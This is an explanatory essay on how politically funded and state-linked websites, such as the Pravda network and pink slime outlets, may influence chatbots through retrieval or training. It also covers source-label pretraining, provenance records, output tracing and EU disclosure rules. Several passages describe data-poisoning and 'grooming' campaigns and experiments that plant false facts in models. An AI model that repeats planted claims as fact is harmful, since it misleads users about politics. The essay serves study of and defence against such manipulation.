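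The Harvard study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, doesn't show that NewsGuard was wrong. It was a self-described "small-scale analysis" and left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots. Coverage may also have improved between the two studies, with fact-checks filling gaps that false stories had occupied. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The Harvard study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no references to Pravda sites for that question. When a writer at UTS tried the same story on ChatGPT and Copilot, both called it false and linked to fact-checks.

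Gaps in coverage and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. The distinction matters mostly for the remedy, because reliable reporting can fill a gap whether or not someone exploited it, while blocking one network leaves the gap open to others. American pink slime sites may benefit from similar gaps in local coverage, and NewsGuard's test of those sites also concerned only candidates and issues that the sites had covered.

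### When "trained" means retrieved

A citation shows that the chatbot's software found a page when the user asked a question, but the model may not have trained on that page. The Hanover Institute's first reports appeared on August 6, and Politico published its test results on August 14. Pretraining and releasing a large model takes months, so ChatGPT and Perplexity must have found the reports through retrieval. According to The Guardian, the reports also went online too late for Common Crawl's July crawl.

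Clock Tower X's sites are old enough to be in some training data. The Guardian found that seven of them appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July index, which is about one page in seven million for a crawl of typical size. Drop Site calls the sites' share "a drop in the bucket", but it also cites the experiment with 250 malicious documents. That experiment didn't test opinions about a widely discussed war.

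News coverage often blurs this difference. Drop Site's headline says Israel is paying to "train" chatbots. Responsible Statecraft later wrote that Drop Site had found chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, "successfully trained on data from those websites." A chatbot's citation of a site, or a page's presence in Common Crawl, is not enough to show that the chatbot was trained on it. The OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, an AI-generated entry, also describes the campaign as manipulating "training data". Calcalist is more careful and distinguishes influencing what a chatbot retrieves from retraining its model.

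The same problem affects claims about Pravda. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that chatbots' training data includes the network's content, but NewsGuard tested answers, not training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story without citing Pravda may therefore have taken it from another source.

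A lack of citations doesn't rule out training either. Cleveland-Stout considers training the more worrying route because a chatbot that repeats something from its training data "won't even cite the sources." To test for it, a researcher would have to turn web search off and ask about a distinctive phrase or figure that appeared first on the paid site. The test would need a model whose training data ends after the page went online, and an older version whose data ends before then, to check whether the model could have guessed the answer. If only the newer model produced the phrase or figure, it had probably trained on the site's text, though perhaps from a copy on another site.

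## Training models with the source attached

In ordinary pretraining, the model is not trained on a page's address, even if the corpus stores it. A developer can change this by putting the address before each document in the training text. Researchers call this metadata conditioning, and the label is usually the web domain.

### From p(text) to p(text | source)

Ordinary pretraining fits p(text), the probability of a document's words, by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over its tokens. Metadata conditioning fits p(text | source label). With a label c in front of the document, it lowers the sum of

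−log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

In the usual version, both sums cover only the document's own tokens. The model reads the label, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the label. An article by Elm County Future, the invented political committee, would look like this in each form:

| | Label (no loss) | Document (loss on every token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | None | Under our candidate, the county's debt fell by 30 percent. |
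| Metadata conditioning | URL: elmcountyfuture.example | Under our candidate, the county's debt fell by 30 percent. |

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the difference with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to work out from the words so far which of the two it is reading. Its prediction is an average over the possible sources s:

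p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₛ p(xₜ | s, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(s | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Without a source label, a model's prediction of the next word depends on what each source would write next and how likely each source is, given the text so far. A label identifies the source, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Wikipedia and Reddit are easy to tell apart after a sentence or two, so a label soon adds little. A pink slime site imitates a real local paper, so the source should stay uncertain for longer and a label should be more informative.

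### MeCo

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this approach. Its method, MeCo, puts the domain name in front of every document for the first 90 percent of training and omits it for the last 10 percent, so that the model also works without it.

Gao and colleagues used MeCo to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. Without any label in the prompt, it averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, so MeCo got the same score with a third less data. MeCo also raised the average for models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and for two other corpora. A gain of one point is small, and the team had the resources for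 only one run of each experiment, though they estimate that the variation between runs is low.

The plain-text stage was essential. A model trained on labelled documents throughout scored only 50.3 percent when the test had no labels.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string, the average stayed at 56.7. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents shared a source, not from the meaning of the names. A model could therefore use "Elm County Future" as a label even with no other information about the committee, as long as the same words appeared on all the committee's articles.

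A user can also put a domain in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model answered 54.7 percent of questions correctly without a domain, 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited each test raised the model's ten-test average by half a point, but hardly changed an ordinary model's average. The labels therefore still influenced the MeCo model after the plain-text stage.

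### Which labels speed up training

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) of EPFL, a Swiss university, report a similar reduction in training data with a different setup. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. With the full web address placed before each page's text, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or for topic and format did not speed up training, and adding them to the address cancelled its benefit.

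The saving appeared only when the test prompt contained five worked examples. With no examples, the model trained on addresses averaged 46.9 percent and the ordinary one 46.7. The group also tried MeCo's schedule and, with five examples in the prompt, found no average improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. The size of the saving is therefore uncertain and may depend on how people use the model.

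The follow-up paper *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) partly revised the result on quality and topic, finding that these labels can help if they are fine-grained. Quality scores rounded to three levels again did nothing, but scores to one decimal place worked as well as web addresses. With free-form topic descriptions, a model trained on 80 billion tokens matched the ordinary model. The paper also found that the end of a web address often summarizes the page, which makes the next words easier to predict. Some of the benefit of a full address may therefore come from this summary rather than from identifying the source.

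By this standard, the label "paid political content" is probably too coarse to speed up training, but a funder's name might be specific enough. Neither group tested whether labels made a model give a source less weight. The topic labels in the first EPFL experiments helped steer what the model wrote even though they didn't speed up its training. A lab that judged sponsorship labels only by benchmark scores could therefore reject labels that are useful in other ways.

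### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a disadvantage in experiments with artificial languages. Their grammars had five levels of rules with two options at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices behind a sequence. The label was hidden in half of the training sequences.

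At test time the researchers hid every label, gave the model the start of a sequence and checked whether it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Choices the training labels revealed | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

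The two-factor formula explains the pattern. Labels improve the first factor, the model's knowledge of what each grammar produces, but give it less practice at the second, working out which grammar it is reading. When an unlabeled prompt is long, the model can infer the grammar from the text, and its better knowledge of that grammar can help. When the prompt is short, there is too little text to identify the grammar. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. On the shortest prompts, the classifiers did about as well as guessing for the models with three or five labels, but much better for the model without labels.

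This fits the EPFL result, in which only prompts with worked examples showed a benefit. The collapse to zero is unlikely to occur with real web text, which is far more varied and redundant than 32 grammars. But people often ask chatbots short questions, such as "Did the candidate cut Elm County's debt?" These give little indication of which source's account the model is about to repeat, and a model that has relied on labels may be worse at identifying that source.

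### Source-aware training

Putting a source label in front of a document teaches the model to predict what that source writes. To tell a user where a claim came from, the model has to predict the source from the text, p(source | text). *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to teach this.

The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames. They continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions and give the identifier of the document that supported each answer. This second, instruction stage used only half of the documents, so the researchers could test whether the model had learned to cite the other half.

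Citation accuracy depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of the document. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. With random digits as identifiers, the figure was 39.8 percent. Repeating the identifier added about 80 percent to the training text. The alternative was to put it once at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it, which made every answer longer.

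Khalifa and colleagues think that a model associates a single identifier at the end of a document with the document as a whole, not with the individual facts in it. A sponsorship notice in a footer also comes at the end. A model could learn that "Paid for by Elm County Future" follows the article and still be unable to name the committee when someone asks about the 30 percent figure. Keeping footers in the corpus may therefore do less for disclosure than it seems.

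Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, found the same weakness with more realistic text. They used Wikipedia, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, and identified each one by its title. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the title at the end of each chunk of text cited the right document in only 2.4 percent of its citations, both for the scientific papers and for the new documents.

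In a test on the new documents, more repetition raised the share of titles the model could recall from a full document to 74.6 percent, up from 27.0, but the share it could name after answering a question fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. The model did better with a large set of generated exercises that asked about facts in different words and required it to use the titles. The share of correct citations then rose to 32.6 percent for the papers and 24.4 percent for the new documents. The exercises contained seven times as many tokens as the original documents.

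Naming a sponsor should be easier than naming a document, since one sponsor may be behind thousands of articles. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by giving each of five datasets a single tag during later training instead of pretraining. When a developer put a special marker before a question, the model added a tag identifying the dataset its answer came from. The tag was correct about 96 percent of the time on average.

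However, the five datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors. A separate small model that Mo and colleagues trained to classify the answers did slightly better, at about 98 percent. Much of the success may therefore come from recognising the subject. DebugLM still worked when the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, but this changed the format, not the subject. Text from two committees that support the same candidate would be much harder to tell apart.

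### Labels in a large model and on news

At least one developer has used source labels on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters. In pretraining, each example began with a readable label giving its content type, language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict the label. After that it only read the label, because the developers expected it to have learned how to use it by then. This makes it hard to argue that labels are impractical for large models, but it isn't evidence about how labels affect political answers.

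When a source label comes before an article, the model predicts the label without the text. Predicting it can therefore teach the model only how common each label is, not how to identify a source from an article. A developer who wants a model both to treat a sponsor's articles differently and to name the sponsor may need to put a label at the front and also train the model in attribution.

The 2026 training experiment closest to political text seems to be *MAPLE*, which used news articles. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on articles from many countries, with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They tested the models on 1,700 pairs of questions that have different answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes the census. Politics and government was one of eight subject areas.

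Models trained with and without labels both got the country and continent in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, the models trained with labels changed their preferred answer correctly in 24.1 percent of pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for those trained without them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent. The gains are modest, and the researchers didn't repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. When they tested how well the models predicted new articles, web addresses alone provided most of the benefit. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend keeping this information when preparing a corpus.

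Their experiment is evidence that models can learn which facts go with which place. A sponsor label is different, because the facts about Elm County's debt are the same whoever paid for the article. The model would have to learn that one source's account is selective or wrong, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tests source names directly on political news, but in prompts rather than in training. Swapping the names of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets noticeably changed which news stories the models selected. They selected stories with a right-leaning perspective more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. A source label may therefore trigger a model's existing preference for a source, which could distort its answers as easily as correct them.

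No 2026 experiment appears to have pretrained a model with labels that name political sponsors. Any prediction about how these methods would affect sponsorship signals is therefore an inference from tests on general knowledge, citations and geography.

### A label that names the funder

For Elm County Future's article, a sponsorship label could read:

> Site: elmcountyfuture.example. Publisher: Elm County Future. Paid for by: Elm County Future, a political committee.

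Anyone who knows the committee can identify the sponsor from this page's domain alone. The separate funder field matters more on the other three invented pages.

| Page | What a domain label would identify | What the funder field could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Elm County Courier-Post, the pink slime site | A site that sounds like a newspaper | "Unknown", unless someone has traced the donor |
| Press release against the methane bill | The distributor | The gas producers' association |
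| Foreign ministry's commentary under a false name | A reputable newspaper | "Unknown", unless someone matches the text to a foreign agent's filing |

The sponsorship label has to have separate values for "unknown" and "none". If a developer's software wrote "none" whenever it found no sponsorship notice, the Courier-Post would get the same label as an independent paper. Because even random strings can group documents effectively, the model would learn to treat the two as the same kind of source.

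The label above is perhaps 30 tokens long. The average pink slime article has 134 words, or about 180 tokens, so the label would make it a sixth longer. A developer could save space by replacing the funder's name with a short code, because the random strings worked as well as real domains. But the model couldn't connect a code to what it has learned about the funder from other pages, or tell a user what the code stood for.

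### Whether plain text would blend the sources again

The plain-text stage creates a problem for anyone who hopes to keep paid claims behind their labels. Suppose 40 percent of the training text about Elm County's debt comes from the committee and 60 percent from a local paper that gives a lower figure. Asked how far the debt fell, the committee's text continues with "30 percent" nine times in ten and the paper's one time in ten. Without a label, a model that fits this mixture perfectly gives the committee's figure with probability

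0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

If the plain-text stage contains the same mixture, the model's default answer is 0.42 whether or not the earlier training used labels. Labels would let the model separate the two accounts only when a prompt names a source. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so labels might still have some effect on the default answer. Higuchi and colleagues found that labels made no significant difference to average prediction error when they were absent at test time, as one would expect from this argument.

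MeCo's results support the same conclusion. Its model saw source labels on 90 percent of its training text, yet it answered general questions without labels better than an ordinary model did. Models can evidently use what they learned from labelled text when no label is present. There is no obvious reason why this would be true of facts from an encyclopedia but not of a committee's claims.

A developer could instead leave politically funded articles out of the plain-text stage. In the example, a model that fitted that stage perfectly would give the committee's figure with probability 0.1. A real model would probably fall between 0.1 and 0.42, because it would still have learned from the labelled articles.

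There is some evidence that this kind of separation can work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a finished model on documents supporting thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. The training data also included ordinary questions without a tag, paired with the original model's answers, to keep its normal behaviour unchanged. The model kept most of its ability to distinguish real people, places and things from fictional ones, while models trained on unlabelled documents about a single false fact lost much of it. But each tag stated the false claim itself, which gives the model far more information than a funder's name would.

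The meaning of the label also seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to keep a model from believing plausible claims, but an instruction to pretend worked. They think it worked because training then changed how the model plays a role, not its ordinary beliefs. "Paid for by Elm County Future" is much closer to a warning than to an instruction to pretend. It is also a weak warning, and most paid political claims are plausible, so the funder's name alone would probably not keep those claims out of the model's default answers.

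Putting a label in the prompt at run time has better support. The company running a chatbot could add the name of a trusted source to each question, as Gao and colleagues did with Fact Monster. But for political questions, the company would have to decide which source to trust, and many users would object to any choice. Someone could also use a committee's label to produce unlimited text in its voice. Gao and colleagues didn't study how labels interact with the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so the effect might be weaker in a finished product.

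### Rare sites

Many politically funded sites may have too few pages in a corpus for a model to learn what their labels mean. In DCLM, the most common 2 percent of domains have more than 100 documents each and make up 65 percent of the data. When Gao and colleagues replaced all the rarer domains with "unknown", the model did slightly worse than with full labels, so the rarer labels help as a group. But that doesn't show how much the model learned about any one domain, and none of these experiments establishes how many documents a model needs to learn what a label means.

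A label for the funder or network would combine evidence from many sites. If a corpus had 20 pages from each of the 967 Metric Media outlets in NELA-PS, the model would have 20 examples of each domain label and 19,340 of the network label. The network label would be less specific about place, but it would group the articles by who controls them. A developer could include both, although the EPFL groups found that combining labels sometimes removed the benefit of using one.

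Even a label the model has learned well can't supply missing coverage. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, labels didn't make up for the missing data. The same would apply to a school board that only a pink slime site covers.

### Copies on other sites

A source label helps only with the copies that carry it. In the study of Chinese state media by Waight and colleagues, only about one matching document in eight was on a known government or news domain. Domain labels would attribute the rest to other sites. Training would then make the model more likely to produce the official phrases after those labels too, and it could reasonably treat the phrases as common knowledge instead of one source's wording.

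Near-duplicate removal adds to the problem because it keeps an arbitrary copy. If it kept a hobby site's copy of Elm County Future's article, the label would name the hobby site, and training would never pair the article with the committee's name.

Labels can also attribute too much to a network. Pink slime sites republish Associated Press stories, and a network label on those stories would present ordinary wire reporting as the network's own work and make the label a less reliable guide to everything else it covers. A separate field for the first publisher would prevent this, but someone would have to compare texts to trace each story to its source before training began.

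## Keeping records of source and sponsor in datasets

A developer can put "Paid for by: Elm County Future" in front of an article only if the dataset still contains the committee's name when training begins. Keeping the name mostly requires saving text that the pipeline already has. Sites that never disclosed a sponsor are much harder to deal with, because somebody has to decide which sites belong on a list.

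### Saving what the extractor deletes

An extractor can leave a footer out of the article and still save the sponsorship notice in a separate field. Trafilatura already saves copyright licences this way. Its metadata code checks the links in footers, and in any block with "footer" in its name, and stores a Creative Commons licence if it finds one. It also collects the author, date, site name and page address, but it doesn't look for a sponsor. A programmer could add a similar search for phrases such as "paid for by" and "on behalf of". It would also be worth saving the text of any block that the extractor deletes because of a name like "sponsor-notice".

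Such a search would make mistakes. For example, an article about campaign finance may quote somebody else's disclaimer. The program should therefore save the whole sentence and its position on the page so that a person can check it later. The search would also need separate phrases for notices in other languages.

Even the existing fields can mislead. When a page gives an address in its code, Trafilatura records that address instead of the one the crawler visited. If a site reposts an article and correctly gives the original's address, the record identifies the first publisher but not the site that served the copy. A dataset should therefore store both addresses.

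None of this recovers a sponsor for the Elm County Courier-Post, the invented pink slime site, whose pages have no notice.

### Keeping the address of every copy

A dataset can remove duplicate texts and still record where the copies appeared. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic web dataset that reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts. For each text, the dataset keeps a summary of the addresses where it appeared, the times of the visits and the number of captures. With about seven documents per text and perhaps 100 characters for each address and date, the history of a text would take about 700 characters, roughly the length of an average pink slime article.

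The dataset also links different texts found at the same web address at different times. Those links would reveal a site that had rewritten its funding page, as the Hanover Institute did.

*RefinedGAW* groups only texts that match exactly, so a copy with one added credit line counts as a separate text with no link to the original. To rebuild a repost chain, a developer would also have to group near-duplicates and save those groups. Pipelines such as FineWeb's already compute these groups to delete copies, so the extra work is mostly storing them.

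Finding the first publisher within a group involves some guesswork, because the crawler may reach a copy before the original and the date on a page can be wrong. Horne and Gruppi's software checked news feeds every 12 hours, which gives a good independent check on a page's date, but Common Crawl may visit a page months after publication or never.

Some developers keep only a count of the copies. The TxT360 corpus, described in *LLM360 K2* (2025), stores the number of duplicates found for each document. The paper points out that people may copy a page because it is good or for other reasons, and suggests using such information to weight documents. A later paper on the same corpus, *K2-V2* (2025), says the most important benefit of near-duplicate removal is control over how often documents repeat in training.

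Recording only the number of copies is risky for politically funded text, because a story on 40 sites in one network gets the same count as a story that 40 independent newspapers chose to reprint. A developer who repeated heavily copied documents more often in the training data would restore the advantage that the network had lost when duplicates were removed. If the dataset also kept each copy's web address and owner, the developer could count owners instead, which would give one for the network and 40 for the newspapers.

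### A sample record

Suppose Elm County Future publishes its article on the county's debt, and the Courier-Post and a local hiking club both repost it. Near-duplicate removal happens to keep the hiking club's copy, which has no notice. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy kept | elmhikers.example, crawled March 14 | Crawl record |
| Address given in the page's code | elmcountyfuture.example | Page code |
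| Other copies | elmcountyfuture.example, dated March 2, crawled March 20; elmcountycourierpost.example, dated March 3, crawled March 9 | Near-duplicate group |
| Probable first publisher | Elm County Future | Earliest page date, plus the address in the code |
| Notice on this copy | None found | Extractor |
| Notice on another copy | "Paid for by Elm County Future" | Footer of the committee's page |
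| Sponsor of the text | Elm County Future | Notice, matched to an election filing |
| Owner of the site that served this copy | Elm County Hiking Club | "About" page |

The crawler reached the Courier-Post's copy first, so the crawl dates alone would have pointed to the wrong publisher. The record also lists the text's sponsor separately from the site's owner. Nobody paid the hiking club, but a single "sponsor" field could make the rest of its pages look like paid content.

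### Lists of networks and the disputes about them

When a page has no notice, the easiest way for a developer to find the funder is to look up the domain in a list. NELA-PS assigns each of its 1,093 outlets to a network, based on earlier research by Priyanjana Bengani. The research group CheckFirst maintains a dashboard for Russia's Pravda network with contributions from DFRLab, which used the dashboard to find Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

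Government filings can add names that no list has. A developer could compare an article's text with the copies of materials that foreign agents file with the Justice Department, or look for a site's company in election filings. American nonprofits also file tax returns, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names. A match may identify a site's owner and its income without showing who provided the money.

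Operators can get around a list by moving to a new domain. Horne and Gruppi found that the 967 Metric Media outlets used five server addresses, so a new "local newspaper" on one of those servers would deserve a closer look. But unrelated sites often share a commercial server, and NELA-PS replaces the real addresses with codes, so a developer would have to look them up again. Copied text is better evidence, because near-duplicate removal will group a renamed site with its old sister sites if it keeps running the network's template stories. Horne and Gruppi call the lines between the networks "blurry at best", though, so copying shows a connection more reliably than it shows which company is in charge. Each entry in a list also needs dates, because someone else may buy the domain.

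The more serious objection is that the people who make a list decide what is on it. NELA-PS has no left-leaning networks. A developer who relied on it alone would label Metric Media's sites in Ohio but leave TiffinOhio, which has ties to Democrats, looking like an ordinary newspaper. NewsGuard covers both left- and right-leaning sites, but conservatives have long accused it of judging right-leaning outlets more harshly, which it denies. I think any list of partisan sites will face this objection, because people disagree about whether the problem is concealment, automation or slant.

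Recording a site's owner, the filing that names the owner, and the date would avoid part of the dispute over labels, because critics can check those facts without first agreeing on a definition of "pink slime." But a researcher who investigates only conservative sites can still produce a lopsided list, even if every entry is true. Publishing the criteria for choosing sites along with the list would at least let other people find the gaps.

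### Excluding a site, reducing its weight or labelling it

A developer who knows that a site is politically funded can leave it out of training, train on it less, or keep it with a label. DFRLab favours filtering, arguing that a company can block a bad domain from live search at any time but can't remove a page from a trained model without retraining the model.

| Use of the record | Cost in coverage | Who suffers if an independent outlet is on the list by mistake |
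|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Everything on the site, including facts that no other site reports | The outlet, and people who ask about the area it covers |
| Reduce weight | Weaker knowledge of those facts | The same people, less severely, but the error is harder to notice |
| Keep with a label | Little or none, apart from the space the label takes up | The outlet, which a chatbot may describe as paid for, and users who believe this |

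Under all three, a paid site that is missing from the list goes into training as ordinary news, and users bear that error.

Excluding a whole domain also removes the legitimate reporting on it, such as copied Associated Press stories. Those stories exist elsewhere, so the loss should be small if the pipeline excludes domains before it removes duplicates. Suppose a wire story appears on one real newspaper's site and nine network sites. If the pipeline removes duplicates first and keeps one copy at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the surviving copy is from a network site, in which case excluding the network deletes the story from the corpus.

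Excluding a domain also leaves copies of its text on other sites. In the Chinese case, only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. A developer who had saved the near-duplicate groups could exclude those copies too, but would still miss documents that share only a passage.

Reducing a site's weight works well only if other sources cover the same subject. In the earlier example, the committee supplied 40 percent of the text about Elm County's debt, and a model that fitted the mixture perfectly gave the committee's figure 42 percent of the time. If each of the committee's documents counted only a quarter as much, its share of the training text would become

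(0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6) = 0.14.

The model would then give the committee's figure about 21 percent of the time. But if the committee's site is the only source on the subject, its share is 100 percent at any weight above zero. Giving the site less weight may mean the model learns the claim poorly, but it doesn't add a competing account.

If a pink slime site is the only outlet covering a school board, excluding its articles would leave the model without information about the board, while reducing their weight would only give the same coverage less influence. Keeping the articles with a label preserves the facts, including the meeting dates and budget figures that make up much of these sites' output. It is uncertain whether a model would learn from the label to discount the rest.

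For a dataset that other people will use, it seems best to keep both the text from partisan sites and the record of its source and sponsor. Users can then exclude or down-weight the sites, and reverse that choice if the list of sites turns out to be wrong. Removing the sites before release would take that choice away from users.

### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Software may be able to find the source of a claim afterwards if the model can't provide it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public.

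OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of words in the model's answer that also occur exactly in the training data. Its search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. Each step of a search can discard half the remaining positions, so searching four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. The tool then retrieves documents that contain the matching runs and ranks them by how closely they resemble the answer.

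OLMoTrace looks for exact word matches, so even light rewriting makes the true source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variable and function names had been changed. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. Rewording would presumably cause the same problem in political text, whether a pink slime site or the model itself had reworded the story.

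A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same sentence from another copy, or put it together from common phrases.

Tracing can only reveal what the dataset has kept. If the corpus contains the hiking club's copy, the tool will lead to the hiking club. With the sample record attached, the software could show "Paid for by Elm County Future" beside the matching sentence, even though the model had never learned who the sponsor was. This may be a more realistic way to disclose sponsors than teaching models to cite their training data, which has worked poorly for individual documents. Outsiders can't trace the output of closed models this way, but a lab could build the same kind of index of its own data.

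### Provenance standards

Several groups have tried to standardise the records that come with data. Most of their standards describe a dataset as a whole, which is too coarse for recording sponsorship because a web corpus contains text from millions of publishers.

| Standard | What it describes | Field for who funded a text | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | A dataset | No, only for who funded the dataset | Fairly common in research |
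| Data Provenance Initiative | Datasets and their sources | No | Public audits and a searchable collection |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset that one organisation passes to another | No | Companies, including IBM, have tested them |
| C2PA credentials | A single file or text | No standard field, but signers can add their own | Common for images, rare for text |

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of researchers who audit AI datasets. Its first large audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70 percent of them. This is discouraging for sponsorship, since a licence is easier to find than a funder and companies have legal reasons to care about licences. The initiative's records include a dataset's creators, licence and original text sources. They would help someone learn that a dataset came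 from news sites, but not who paid for a particular article.

The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, released the first full version of its standards in 2024. The fields include the issuer, source, collection method, dates, licence and intended use. They suit a bank that buys a customer dataset from a supplier, but a record for a web crawl could accurately list Common Crawl as the source and be complete without naming any publisher.

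The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) works at the right level, that of the individual file. A publisher attaches a signed statement to a file, and software can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the file since. For plain text, the specification describes a way to store the statement in invisible characters. A program that cleans up unusual characters would probably delete them, and removing a menu or footer from the signed text would break the check. A crawl pipeline would therefore have to read the statement before extracting the text and save the result in a separate field.

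A valid C2PA credential identifies the signer, who may not be the sponsor. The Courier-Post could sign its articles under its own name and still hide the donor. Credentials would be more useful for showing that a reposted Associated Press story came from the Associated Press, if the agency signed it and the reposting site did not change the text.

### The European summary of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which includes a list of the domains from which the developer's own crawlers took the most content. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains by size of content, and small and medium-sized companies the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains,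 whichever is lower.

For a crawl of 30 million domains, a 10 percent list would contain three million, and the cut-off could be quite low. In the DCLM corpus, only about 2 percent of domains have more than 100 documents. The average outlet in NELA-PS published around 7,200 articles in less than three years, so a large company that had crawled a few hundred of an outlet's articles might well have to list its site. The Hanover Institute's 560,000 words could also be enough to put it on the list, if a crawler collected them all. A committee with a dozen pages probably wouldn't be listed.

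Several features of the template make it less likely that such a site would appear:

- The list covers only what the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. If the pages came from Common Crawl, the developer reports Common Crawl as a dataset and doesn't have to list the domains in it.
- A small company's list stops at 1,000 domains for any crawl of more than 20,000, which leaves almost no chance for a local site.
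- Each domain counts separately. Metric Media's sites could be a large source together and still miss the cut-off one by one.
- A copy counts towards the site that hosts it, so a press release appears under its distributor or a newspaper.
- Pages that a chatbot only retrieves live don't have to appear in the mandatory parts.

It is also unclear how to measure size. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and video or all together. If a developer ranked everything together by file size, sites with pictures and videos would fill the list, which could leave text sites out entirely. An average NELA-PS outlet's entire output is about 970,000 words, or roughly six megabytes, no more than a few photographs.

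A listed site would appear only as a domain name, because the template has no field for an owner or sponsor. Someone could still check the names against NELA-PS or a list of Pravda sites. The Commission also encourages developers to answer requests about domains that are not on the list, but this is voluntary and meant for people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders. A researcher asking about a propaganda site might not qualify.

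Few developers had published summaries of their training content by early 2026. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January and found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the documents on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, and Microsoft's document scored lowest. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

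A developer can get a nearly perfect score on the template without listing a single domain. For both Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Blankvoort and colleagues marked the usefulness of the section on crawled data as not applicable, apparently because neither developer had crawled the web itself.

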